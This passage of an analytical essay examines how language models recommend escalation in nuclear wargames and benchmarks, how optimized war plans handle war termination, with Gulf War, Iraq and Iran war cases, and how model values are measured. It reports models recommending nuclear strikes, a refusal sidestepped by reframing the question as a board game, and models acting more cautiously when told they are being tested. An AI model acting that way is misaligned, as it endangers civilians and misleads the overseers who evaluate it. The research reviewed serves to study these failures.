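Payne calls every action from 450 upward tactical nuclear use. But the actions at 850 and 950 are threats or preparations to attack cities, and a player could choose them without firing anything. The totals also include accidents, and *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of them across the 21 games. A model therefore deliberately used a nuclear weapon in at most 95% of the games.

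### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

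By contrast, Claude did worse with a deadline, winning only two of six games against other models, compared with all six without one. GPT-5.2 had played with restraint earlier, so Claude predicted that it would continue to do so and was unprepared when it stopped.

GPT-5.2 may take larger gambles when it is otherwise sure to lose, as many people do. In one game, its explanation for a nuclear strike was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". But the games with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, whoever held less territory at turn 15 lost everything. In another, according to the instructions, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. If defeat is as bad as nuclear war, even a risk-neutral planner should risk war to avoid a certain defeat. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

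Either explanation should worry a military staff. Planners routinely set deadlines, such as the 30 days in the strait plans, and an officer who adds one to a request may not realize that it could change how much risk the AI recommends accepting.

The games gave Schelling mixed support. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline put it at a disadvantage, because its rivals learned that they could safely go further than it would. But nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and more often escalated in response.

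### The same question five times

Payne's models played against an opponent, but a planning staff would more likely ask a model to recommend one option from a list. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice. The benchmark, called NDM Bench, comes from CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads work on Thunderforge and so has a commercial interest in military use of language models. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, which were about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team varied the country and some of the wording, put the options in random order, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

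The models recommended a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. The models recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how an average can mislead a buyer. It recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. A ministry that wanted the most peaceful typical answer might choose Gemini, while one that looked only at each model's worst 5% of answers would probably choose another model. The ministry has to decide which comparison matters, just as it has to choose a rule for judging plans.

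The models' answers also varied between runs. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked one model the same question could therefore receive advice with very different risks. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious, as Gemini's results show.

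The rate of nuclear options also depended on which country was asking for advice. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be appropriate, because their nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When China was asking for advice, a quarter of the explanations that Jensen and colleagues reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

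An informal test of newer models suggests that country names can affect a model's recommendations in less defensible ways. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The model chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test was small and published on a personal website, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

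NDM Bench has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and nobody knows the right rate of nuclear threats. A follower of Schelling might think a rate of 8% is too low in some crises. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking of models' fitness to support nuclear decisions.

The benchmark also does not isolate a model's attitude to risk. A model might recommend a nuclear threat because it accepts more risk, or because it predicts that the threat will work and estimates that the risk is small. To tell these apart, researchers could give a model the probabilities and ask for the largest certain loss it would accept to remove a 3% chance of war. If war is scored as a loss of 2,000 points, a risk-neutral model would accept a certain loss of up to 60 points, and a model that would accept 500 is much more cautious.

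### Role-play, winning and fixed options

A model that plays a reckless leader well may still give sensible advice when asked. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, prone to dramatic gestures and highly tolerant of risk, which explains some of the aggression. But each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, which suggests that the instructions were not the only cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept such games as evidence about language models but not about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about tolerating defeat.

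The scoring of these games is a more serious problem. In Payne's game, the player who took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Deaths did not affect who won. A player who conceded lost territory to an opponent who did not, so the models' refusal to concede may show only that they understood the rules. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, but a similar concession in Payne's game would have lost territory. Other games have the same problem. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy contest between models, nuclear weapons produced 28 of 36 victories under the recent rules, largely because few players attempted a conventional conquest.

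League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result when they let the players set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the comparison with Payne is loose. But between their own versions, the researchers changed the objective. If that change caused the escalation, an official who writes a planning tool's mission statement is also helping to set how much nuclear risk its plans accept.

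The objective only partly explains what models recommend, because different models respond differently to the same one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to beat a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the same prompt was in Japanese.

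Sonnet's explanation for one of these launches was that it "eliminates all uncertainty", which is risk-averse reasoning. The prompt did not mention the people who would die. If losing is the only bad outcome, destroying a defenseless country is the safe choice, because it removes the last small chance of defeat. Making a planner more cautious therefore helps only if the planner counts the right outcomes as catastrophes.

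More realistic simulations can also produce less dramatic results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes repeated simulations of a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and made it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. The wars most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay reports these general patterns without giving rates, so they are hard to compare with the other experiments.

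Fixed options may distort the answers as well. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating a tenth of their scenarios with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the benchmark's topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, mostly by combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy with force in reserve. Only one alternative had a nuclear element. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two expert reviewers judged that the closest listed option was the one the model usually chose. The fixed options therefore leave out some useful detail, but they probably did not cause most of the differences between models.

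Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning or policy unless someone can audit the evidence that it is safe to use. Matlin would instead use such games to look for failures in the models. Most of the objections don't apply to that use, since a model that recommends a needless nuclear strike in a board game has a flaw its developer should know about. Finding no such failure, however, is only limited evidence that a model is safe.

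### A warning that changed the answers

Newer models look more restrained, at least when they are told that their alignment is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each had to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it would be to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values.

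Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 once it was included. This change happened mostly because the models responded less to success and public support, relative to the other factors, not because they responded much more to civilian deaths.

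If a defense ministry's prompts tell a model that it is in a safety test, the model may act more cautiously than it will when planners use it. Chupilkin recommends running the same test with and without that statement. Comparing the results would show officials how much of the caution remains when the prompt reads like ordinary staff work.

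## Whether optimized plans provide for ending the war

The formula for the strait plans scores success on day 30 and counts nothing after that. If the hostile neighbor closed the strait again on day 31, plan A (strikes on the mainland) would keep all 800 of its points. A planner's time horizon, the date after which it stops counting, therefore implies a war aim. A 30-day horizon implies one that few ministers would announce, which is to have the strait open on day 30 regardless of what happens afterwards.

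The government might instead care about whether the strait is open after two years. By then the neighbor may have rearmed after the strikes and closed it again. The table uses the original formula, which subtracts half a point for each of the state's own deaths and nothing for civilian deaths.

| Plan (invented) | Chance open on day 30 | Score | Chance open after two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
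| A: strikes on the mainland | 0.90 | **800** | 0.40 | 300 |
| B: armed escort | 0.75 | 550 | 0.55 | 350 |
| C: blockade and talks | 0.50 | 475 | 0.45 | **425** |

The order reverses, and Plan C comes first. The escort is more likely to leave the strait open, but that advantage is worth only 100 points, while Plan C's 350 fewer deaths are worth 175.

A planner with a short horizon also tends to use up anything that is mainly valuable later. If it counted only the first 30 days, it would give no value to interceptors left after that. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that US forces fired more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors in the Iran war, up to 60% of the stockpile, and cites an estimate that replacing them will take at least three years.

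### Terminal value and discounting

A planner can take later years into account without simulating them. It can stop at day 30 and add a terminal value, which is a score for the situation at that point that represents everything afterwards. Chess programs similarly look several moves ahead and then score the position.

In the strait example, designers could keep the original score and add *T* points multiplied by the chance that the strait is open after two years:

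- Plan A scores 800 + 0.40*T*.
- Plan B scores 550 + 0.55*T*.
- Plan C scores 475 + 0.45*T*.

The strikes rank first if *T* is below about 1,667, and the escort ranks first if it is higher. The talks (Plan C) don't rank first for any value of *T*, although they did when the two-year result replaced the 30-day one. A government that wants the strait open at both 30 days and two years would choose between the strikes and the escort, while one that cares only about the two-year result would choose the talks.

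Discounting makes a future good count for less than the same good today. At a yearly rate *r*, a good worth *V* points in *t* years counts as *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now. If *T* is 2,000, a 5% rate reduces it to 1,814 and the escort scores higher than the strikes, but a 10% rate reduces it to 1,653 and the strikes score higher. An official might leave the discount rate to an accountant without realizing that it could decide whether aircraft bomb the mainland.

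Discounting future money makes sense because a dollar today can earn interest, but that reason doesn't apply to peace. The chances of 0.40 and 0.55 already include uncertainty about the future, so discounting peace for that uncertainty would count it twice. The remaining reason to discount is mostly a preference for having good things sooner, which is a value judgment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a death seven years from now counts about half as much as a death today.

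### Why a longer horizon brings its own trouble

Removing both the discount and the end date would be worse, because a tiny advantage that lasted forever would then outweigh any number of deaths this month.

Forecasts also become less reliable over time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of some event, such as a coup or a new alliance, that makes the original forecasts useless. The chance that they still hold after 24 months is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. If the strait is equally likely to be open or closed when they don't hold, the chance that it is open after two years becomes 0.47 for plan A, 0.51 for B and 0.49 for C. The escort then falls from second place to last, because its advantage has mostly disappeared while the deaths from the escort itself still count in full.

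Distant benefits are also hard to check. An official who wants a war can promise a stable democracy in five years, and nobody can disprove the forecast until long after the war has begun. Planning over a long horizon also requires assuming that the government's aims will stay the same, though they often change during a war.

### Iklé on how wars end

Fred Iklé, who later served as an undersecretary of defense in the Reagan administration, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that planners work out the opening of a war in detail and neglect its end. Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013) summarizes his view that leaders whose decisions could lead to war must have military and diplomatic strategies for ending it on favorable terms.

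One reason for the imbalance is that a staff controls its own first moves and has good data about them, while the end usually depends on a decision by the enemy. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of Iklé's cases was Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The U-boats roughly achieved that rate over the first five months, but Britain kept fighting, and the campaign helped bring the United States into the war. The navy was about right on the tonnage but had little basis for assuming that such losses would make Britain give in.

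Iklé's claim has exceptions. For example, American and British staffs began planning the occupation of Germany well before it surrendered. Still, Chayes and Nolan (2017), in *What Comes Next*, trace the failure to plan for consolidating a victory back to the American Civil War.

### The ceasefire of 1991

The 1991 Gulf War fits Iklé's argument well. After an air campaign of less than six weeks, ground forces drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in four days. Chas Freeman, the US ambassador to Saudi Arabia, had repeatedly asked Washington for war aims and a strategy for ending the war, including on what terms it would end, who would negotiate them and with whom, and why Iraq would prefer them to fighting on or cheating. In an oral history published by ADST (2013), Freeman says that he got no reply because Washington feared a leak. Just before the air war, he cabled a list of objectives that General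 Norman Schwarzkopf would pursue unless told otherwise. Washington did not respond, so the list became Schwarzkopf's working statement of aims.

Freeman overstates the case when he says there was never a statement of war aims. On January 15, 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed a secret directive to drive Iraq from Kuwait, restore Kuwait's government, protect American citizens abroad and promote stability in the Gulf. But a general could not tell from "stability" what to demand at a ceasefire.

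Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals at Safwan, an airfield in southern Iraq, on March 3. According to Freeman, Schwarzkopf had no instructions. In *The Victor*, an Air Force history, Jamieson (2015) writes that the Iraqis quickly accepted Schwarzkopf's terms on prisoners and a ceasefire line. They then asked to fly helicopters, including armed ones, because the bombing had destroyed roads and bridges. Schwarzkopf agreed. Iraqi forces soon used helicopter gunships against rebels, and they killed an estimated 20,000 people in crushing the Shia uprising in the south.

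Schwarzkopf and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later argued that the helicopters made little difference, since Saddam Hussein also had the tanks and artillery of 24 divisions that had not fought in the war. They may be right, but if so, the planning had a larger gap. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to force Saddam out and expected the Iraqi army to do it. Washington was not ready for civilians to rebel while much of the army stayed loyal.

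Freeman's own aims also conflicted. He wanted Iraq to be too weak to threaten the region but strong enough to balance Iran, and the forces that could help balance Iran could also crush a rebellion.

Bush's defenders can reasonably say that he stopped once he had freed Kuwait, and so avoided occupying Iraq. Judged over a few weeks, the war was a great success. Five years later, foreign forces were still protecting a zone for Kurds in northern Iraq.

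### The plan for Iraq after the invasion

The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq included an end to the war in their plans. *After Saddam* (2008), a RAND study for the US Army, reports that in December 2001 General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, briefed President George W. Bush on a plan for a four-phase war. Phase IV would follow the main combat and last for years. By its end, the country was supposed to have a representative government, secure borders, internal order and no weapons of mass destruction.

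Several organizations worked on this phase, but nobody combined their work into a usable plan.

| Who planned | What they prepared | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command and its land headquarters | Plans for operations after combat | They were a low priority beside the combat plan |
| State Department | The Future of Iraq project | The Defense Department largely ignored it |
| A working group under the National Security Council | Detailed humanitarian relief | The expected crisis never came, and its reconstruction plans were vague |
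| Task Force IV, which began work in January 2003 | A postwar military headquarters | It had little influence and closed by the end of March |
| The Pentagon's reconstruction office, also from January 2003 | Advisers for Iraqi ministries and a start in Basra | Its staff saw the war plan only shortly before the invasion |

The most important omission was a plan in case senior officials' assumptions were wrong. The officials expected Iraqis to welcome the troops and the ministries to keep working, and they intended to have only 30,000 to 40,000 troops left in Iraq by the fall of 2003. RAND notes that experience in Bosnia and Kosovo suggested a need for 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. Franks had expected to need up to 250,000, but he stopped the deployment of another division once US forces reached Baghdad. The Iraqi police and army largely dispersed,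 looters damaged much of the infrastructure that the bombing had spared, and an insurgency followed.

A longer horizon would not have exposed this mistake, because a planning program that accepted the officials' assumptions would have predicted a stable Iraq after two years and given the invasion a high terminal value. The planners needed a second forecast in which the police went home. Bensahel (2006), in *Mission Not Accomplished*, names the lack of planning for alternative outcomes as one of the main faults. The case therefore supports only part of Iklé's argument, because officials did think about the aftermath but neither tested their optimism nor gave planning for it enough priority.

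### Political direction or planning method

Defenders of military planners reply that the planning method was sound in both wars and that politicians failed to give direction. There is good evidence for this, including Washington's failure to answer Freeman's cables. RAND found that before the 2003 invasion, Central Command and other organizations repeatedly asked for policy guidance and did not get it, even on whether soldiers or civilians would govern Iraq. The National Security Council issued strategic guidance only in late March, after the war had started. No planning method can supply a decision that only a president has the authority to make, and under Clausewitz's primacy of policy, planners shouldn't try to make it themselves.

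But dividing the war into phases made it easier to treat the last phase as somebody else's job. *How Wars End*, a Council on Foreign Relations book by Gideon Rose, describes the temptation to give civilians the political tasks and generals the military ones, with a handover at the start and end of the war. Franks wanted something like this, and told Washington to attend to "the day after" while he attended to "the day of".

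The combat plan also affected reconstruction. The Pentagon's reconstruction staff had planned to start in Basra as soon as troops secured it, but the war plan sent most forces straight to Baghdad instead of leaving them to secure the rear. That was sensible if the aim was to topple the government quickly. RAND concludes that Central Command treated combat as an end in itself and so arguably made it harder to create a stable Iraq.

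Planning software could make a lack of political direction harder to notice. Freeman knew that nobody had answered him, but a program with no instructions about the end of a war will still return a ranked list, using whatever time horizon its designers chose.

### What doctrine asks

The 2020 edition of *Joint Planning*, a US joint doctrine publication from the Joint Chiefs, calls for planners to consider from the outset how an operation will end. It calls for termination criteria, the standards that the president or the defense secretary approves for when an operation can conclude. It also calls for a military end state, roughly the point after which the president no longer needs armed force as the main means of achieving the remaining national aims.

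A condition is a better stopping point for a plan than a date because someone has to define success. But a military end state still lets planners leave out what happens after the handover to other agencies, which may not be ready to take over, as happened in Iraq in 2003. Three years after the invasion, the Army's Strategic Studies Institute reported continuing debate over who should plan and carry out Phase IV, the operations that follow major combat.

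Micciche (2026), in an Army War College essay, argues for planning early for how a war will end and for taking an "objective approach" to defining political objectives. Evidence can show that force is unlikely to achieve some aim, but not which achievable aims are worth a war.

### The changing end of the Iran war

President Trump expected the Iran war to last four to five weeks. Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) follows his aims and proposed endings through August, and CBS News' *Live Updates* describes the situation on December 4.

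| Date in 2026 | Aim or ending |
|---|---|
| March 2 | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, stop its support for armed groups abroad |
| April 7 | Trump says the military objectives are met; reopening the Strait of Hormuz becomes a condition for ending the war |
| June 17 | A memorandum ends hostilities, reopens the strait and allows 60 days for nuclear talks |
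| July 8 | Trump says he is finished with negotiations |
| August 19 | Trump announces economic warfare and isolation |
| December 4 | The US blockade continues; Iran sets seven conditions for reopening the strait |

Even the starting aims were unclear. On February 28 Trump told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished. A few days later Secretary Hegseth listed four military objectives, which included neither a change of government nor the armed groups, according to Stimson. In April Trump said regime change "was not our goal", the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. An objective function based on Trump's first speech would have differed from one based on Hegseth's list.

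The aims also had different time horizons. A navy can be sunk within five weeks, but there is no date on which anyone could confirm that Iran will never get a nuclear weapon. That aim requires either an agreement that Iran keeps or indefinite enforcement. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* that the June deal left the nuclear program to later talks.

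Reopening the strait became the most urgent aim only after the war began, when Iran closed it in response to the attack. A formula based only on the aims of February would have given no points for keeping it open. By Stimson's account, US forces destroyed 161 naval vessels, but Iran's fast boats and land-based missiles could still threaten shipping. Stimson is strongly critical of the war but considers the campaign against the navy the clearest American success.

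Accounts differ on whether planners overlooked the danger. CNN's *Trump Administration Underestimated War's Impact* (2026) cites several sources who said that the Pentagon and the National Security Council significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Hegseth called the idea "patently ridiculous". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that planning for a war with Iran had always included a closure. These accounts are compatible if the plans existed but senior officials thought they were unlikely to need them. In that case, the officials' error was mainly a wrong prediction, like the assumptions about Iraq in 2003.

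Freeman's question about who would negotiate, and with whom, also mattered here. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which Stimson argues brought more hard-line leaders to power. If so, a scoring system that gave a plan points for killing senior leaders would also have needed to subtract points for making an agreement harder to reach.

The June memorandum left unclear who would control traffic through the strait in the meantime. It said in essence that Iran would, but the United States also tried to move ships along the Omani coast. Alan Eyre of the Middle East Institute told PBS that this ambiguity destroyed the deal. When fighting resumed in July, a US official told Axios that it could last a day or two, a week or a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched the economic campaign in August, he did not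 indicate how long it would last or what it was meant to achieve.

A government may deliberately leave a campaign open-ended, since announcing a deadline tells the enemy how long to hold out. Trump argues that the blockade makes both a deal and renewed military action unnecessary. CBS reports that US forces have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. But a staff comparing plans for such a campaign still has to choose a time horizon. Escorting tankers may look much better than making concessions over three months, but the cost of the escorts could reverse that over ten years.

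The evidence about AI's role in these decisions is thin. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, passes on a diplomat's impression that AI helped with operations but not strategy (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). The diplomat only presumed that the US had used AI for strategy at all. Marcus suggests that AI would have done badly at strategy because it understands the world poorly, has trouble with new situations, and tends to flatter users. The tendency to flatter is the most relevant to ending a war. If an official expects the enemy's government to collapse and the model's answer confirms this, the forecast of the aftermath will be too favorable, and so will any terminal value based on it. Just before the war, however, a reader of the post had asked the Chinese model DeepSeek how likely the United States was to replace Iran's government with one it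 could tolerate, and the answer was basically zero.

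## Whether instructions can set a language model's values

A language model has no written value weights for an official to change. The nearest equivalent is an instruction in ordinary words, such as "avoid civilian deaths even if it takes longer". The model will probably respond with a plan that mentions civilians, but it may not trade deaths against delay at the rate the official intended.

### Where a model's priorities come from

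At least four things affect what a model recommends, and different people control them.

| Source of priorities | Who controls it | What a defense ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in the first stage of training | The developer, and indirectly everyone who wrote the text | Very little |
| Later training on examples and ratings | The developer | Ask for changes, or retrain a model whose parameters are public |
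| The prompt | The vendor writes standing instructions and an officer adds a request | Read it and rewrite it |
| Surrounding software | The company that builds the planning tool | Set terms in the contract |

Training text may strongly influence a model's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models and found that more capable models had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text. If so, changing suppliers may alter an AI planner's priorities less than a buyer expects.

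Later training can move those priorities toward a chosen set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Another language model played all the citizens, using profiles from US census data, so the votes may not reflect the preferences of real citizens.

The effect of surrounding software is harder to isolate. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on the model GPT-5-mini, recommended emergency care in only about 48% of clear emergencies in a published test. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini itself how likely each patient was to need emergency care. Those estimates could have identified more of the emergencies without increasing false alarms. Outsiders cannot tell how much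 of the gap came from the service's instructions and safeguards, because the company has not disclosed them.

The US government has made only general demands about models' values. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with exceptions for national security systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also rejected ideological tuning. A vendor could satisfy both documents with a model that gives no weight to allied support.

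### Estimating weights from choices

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that, in a July 2025 crisis exercise, US Army strategists in training proposed a far less aggressive response to a Chinese cyberattack than the one a language model first recommended. A single recommendation is not enough to tell whether the officers put more weight on avoiding a war or expected a milder response to work just as well.

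A choice experiment can, because it tells the model what each plan will achieve and so leaves less room for different predictions:

1. Researchers write many pairs of plans and set the features of each plan, such as its chance of success and its civilian deaths, at random.
2. They ask the model to choose one plan from each pair and record the answers.
3. They fit a logit model, a standard statistical formula that turns the difference between two plans into a probability of choosing one of them.

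Randomizing the plans' features matters because if the deadlier plan always had the better chance of success, nobody could tell how much each feature influenced the choice.

Suppose the fitted value of a plan is

*V* = 0.04 × chance of success (in percentage points) − 0.002 × civilian deaths.

The probability that the model chooses plan A over plan B is then

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)).

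Dividing 0.04 by 0.002 gives the implied exchange rate: one more percentage point of success offsets 20 civilian deaths in the model's choices. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and kills 500 civilians, while plan B has a 70% chance and kills 200. A's ten extra points offset 200 deaths, but A kills 300 more people than B, so the formula gives the model a 45% chance of choosing A. Doubling both coefficients would make the model's choices more consistent, lowering A's chance to 40%, but the exchange rate would still be 20.

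The estimate's accuracy depends on the formula, which assumes that the thousandth death counts as much as the first. Researchers would need to add terms to test this assumption.

### What moved a model toward war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a similar experiment but asked for a score instead of a choice between plans. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it favored ordering a military intervention. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, including a preemptive war and a humanitarian intervention, and set each of seven features to a high or low level, which gave 128 combinations per scenario and 640 vignettes in all. He ran each vignette 100 times, and the 64,000 answers averaged about 35.

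| Feature | Low level | High level | Effect of high level on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
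| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four costs, which concerns Chupilkin, but the size of each effect depends on how far apart the levels are. If the limits are taken literally, each civilian death lowered the score by about a third more than each military death. The score fell by 5.7 points for 5,000 more civilian deaths and by 7.6 points for 9,000 more military deaths.

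The comparison with victory is more worrying. Raising the chance of success by 40 percentage points added 22.9 points to the score, so one percentage point offset roughly 500 civilian deaths. The estimate is crude because "10,000 or more" could mean 10,000 or 100,000, but a minister would probably want to know about it.

Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models. The results seem too varied to call remarkably consistent, as Chupilkin does. The average score ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a better chance of victory lowered Sonnet's score by 7.7 points. All of these models are old, but the chance of success was also the main influence on most of the newer models Chupilkin tested in 2026, at least without the sentence about alignment.

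### Lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues used a related method to measure how models value human lives. They showed models two outcomes, such as different numbers of people in different countries being saved from a terminal illness, and required an answer of "A" or "B". They used many such answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

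The preferences were more consistent than random answers would be. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes also stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method on other models and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

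The size of the exchange rate is less certain than the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value of saving *N* people from a given country with the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate between their citizens' lives is *e*^(*d*/*a*). With *d* = 1.15, the exchange rate is about 3 when *a* = 1 and about 10 when *a* = 0.5. A smaller *a* means that the model's choices depend less on the number of people saved, so even a slight preference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate.

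The question also didn't say that the people in the rejected option would die, so a model could treat the two options as pieces of good news. In an informal rerun that stated the deaths explicitly, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised a different objection. When they gave GPT-4o the option of answering that it was indifferent, it valued lives in different countries equally. Mazeika and colleagues had recognized that models sometimes express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", so they averaged over both orders of the options. This correction is reasonable, but it still counts any slight leaning as a preference.

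The right test for military planning software depends on its task. If the software must rank every target, slight leanings decide the ties, and a forced-choice test shows those leanings. If it can report a tie to an officer, a test with a neutral option is the better guide. The issue seems to persist in newer models, judging by how differently Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated Iranian and American civilians in Fitoussi's small test.

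A model may consistently choose certain outcomes without working harder to bring them about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that seven newer models ranked outcomes consistently. The researchers then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. This somewhat eases the fear that a planning model would work harder for the side it favors. It is less reassuring about recommendations, because a staff asks the model to choose, and the preferences appeared in the models' choices.

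### Telling a model what to value

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called In the Moment to build algorithms that decide as trusted people would in situations where experts disagree. Battlefield triage was a main test case. Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), whose code repository bears the program's initials. Each scenario tested one of six attributes of a decision-maker, such as fairness, risk aversion or sticking to protocol. The researchers gave the model a definition of the attribute and told it to decide as someone high or low in it would.

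| Llama 2 13B | Correct when told "high" | Correct when told "low" |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Instruction | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Instruction and repeated sampling | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The model scores about 50% without instructions because the same answer counts as right for one target and wrong for the other. For the last row, software prompted the model five times to decide as a "high" person and five times as a "low" one, then counted each answer from the unwanted type against the choice it picked. This improved accuracy without changing the model. The method did not work for every model. With Falcon 7B, accuracy for the "high" targets fell from 60.6% to 46.5%.

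*ALIGN*, a later study by the same group, tested four models and found that instructions raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. But on risk aversion, Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 50% while Qwen 2.5 32B reached 87.5%. A commander who asked both models for a cautious plan might therefore get one only from Qwen.

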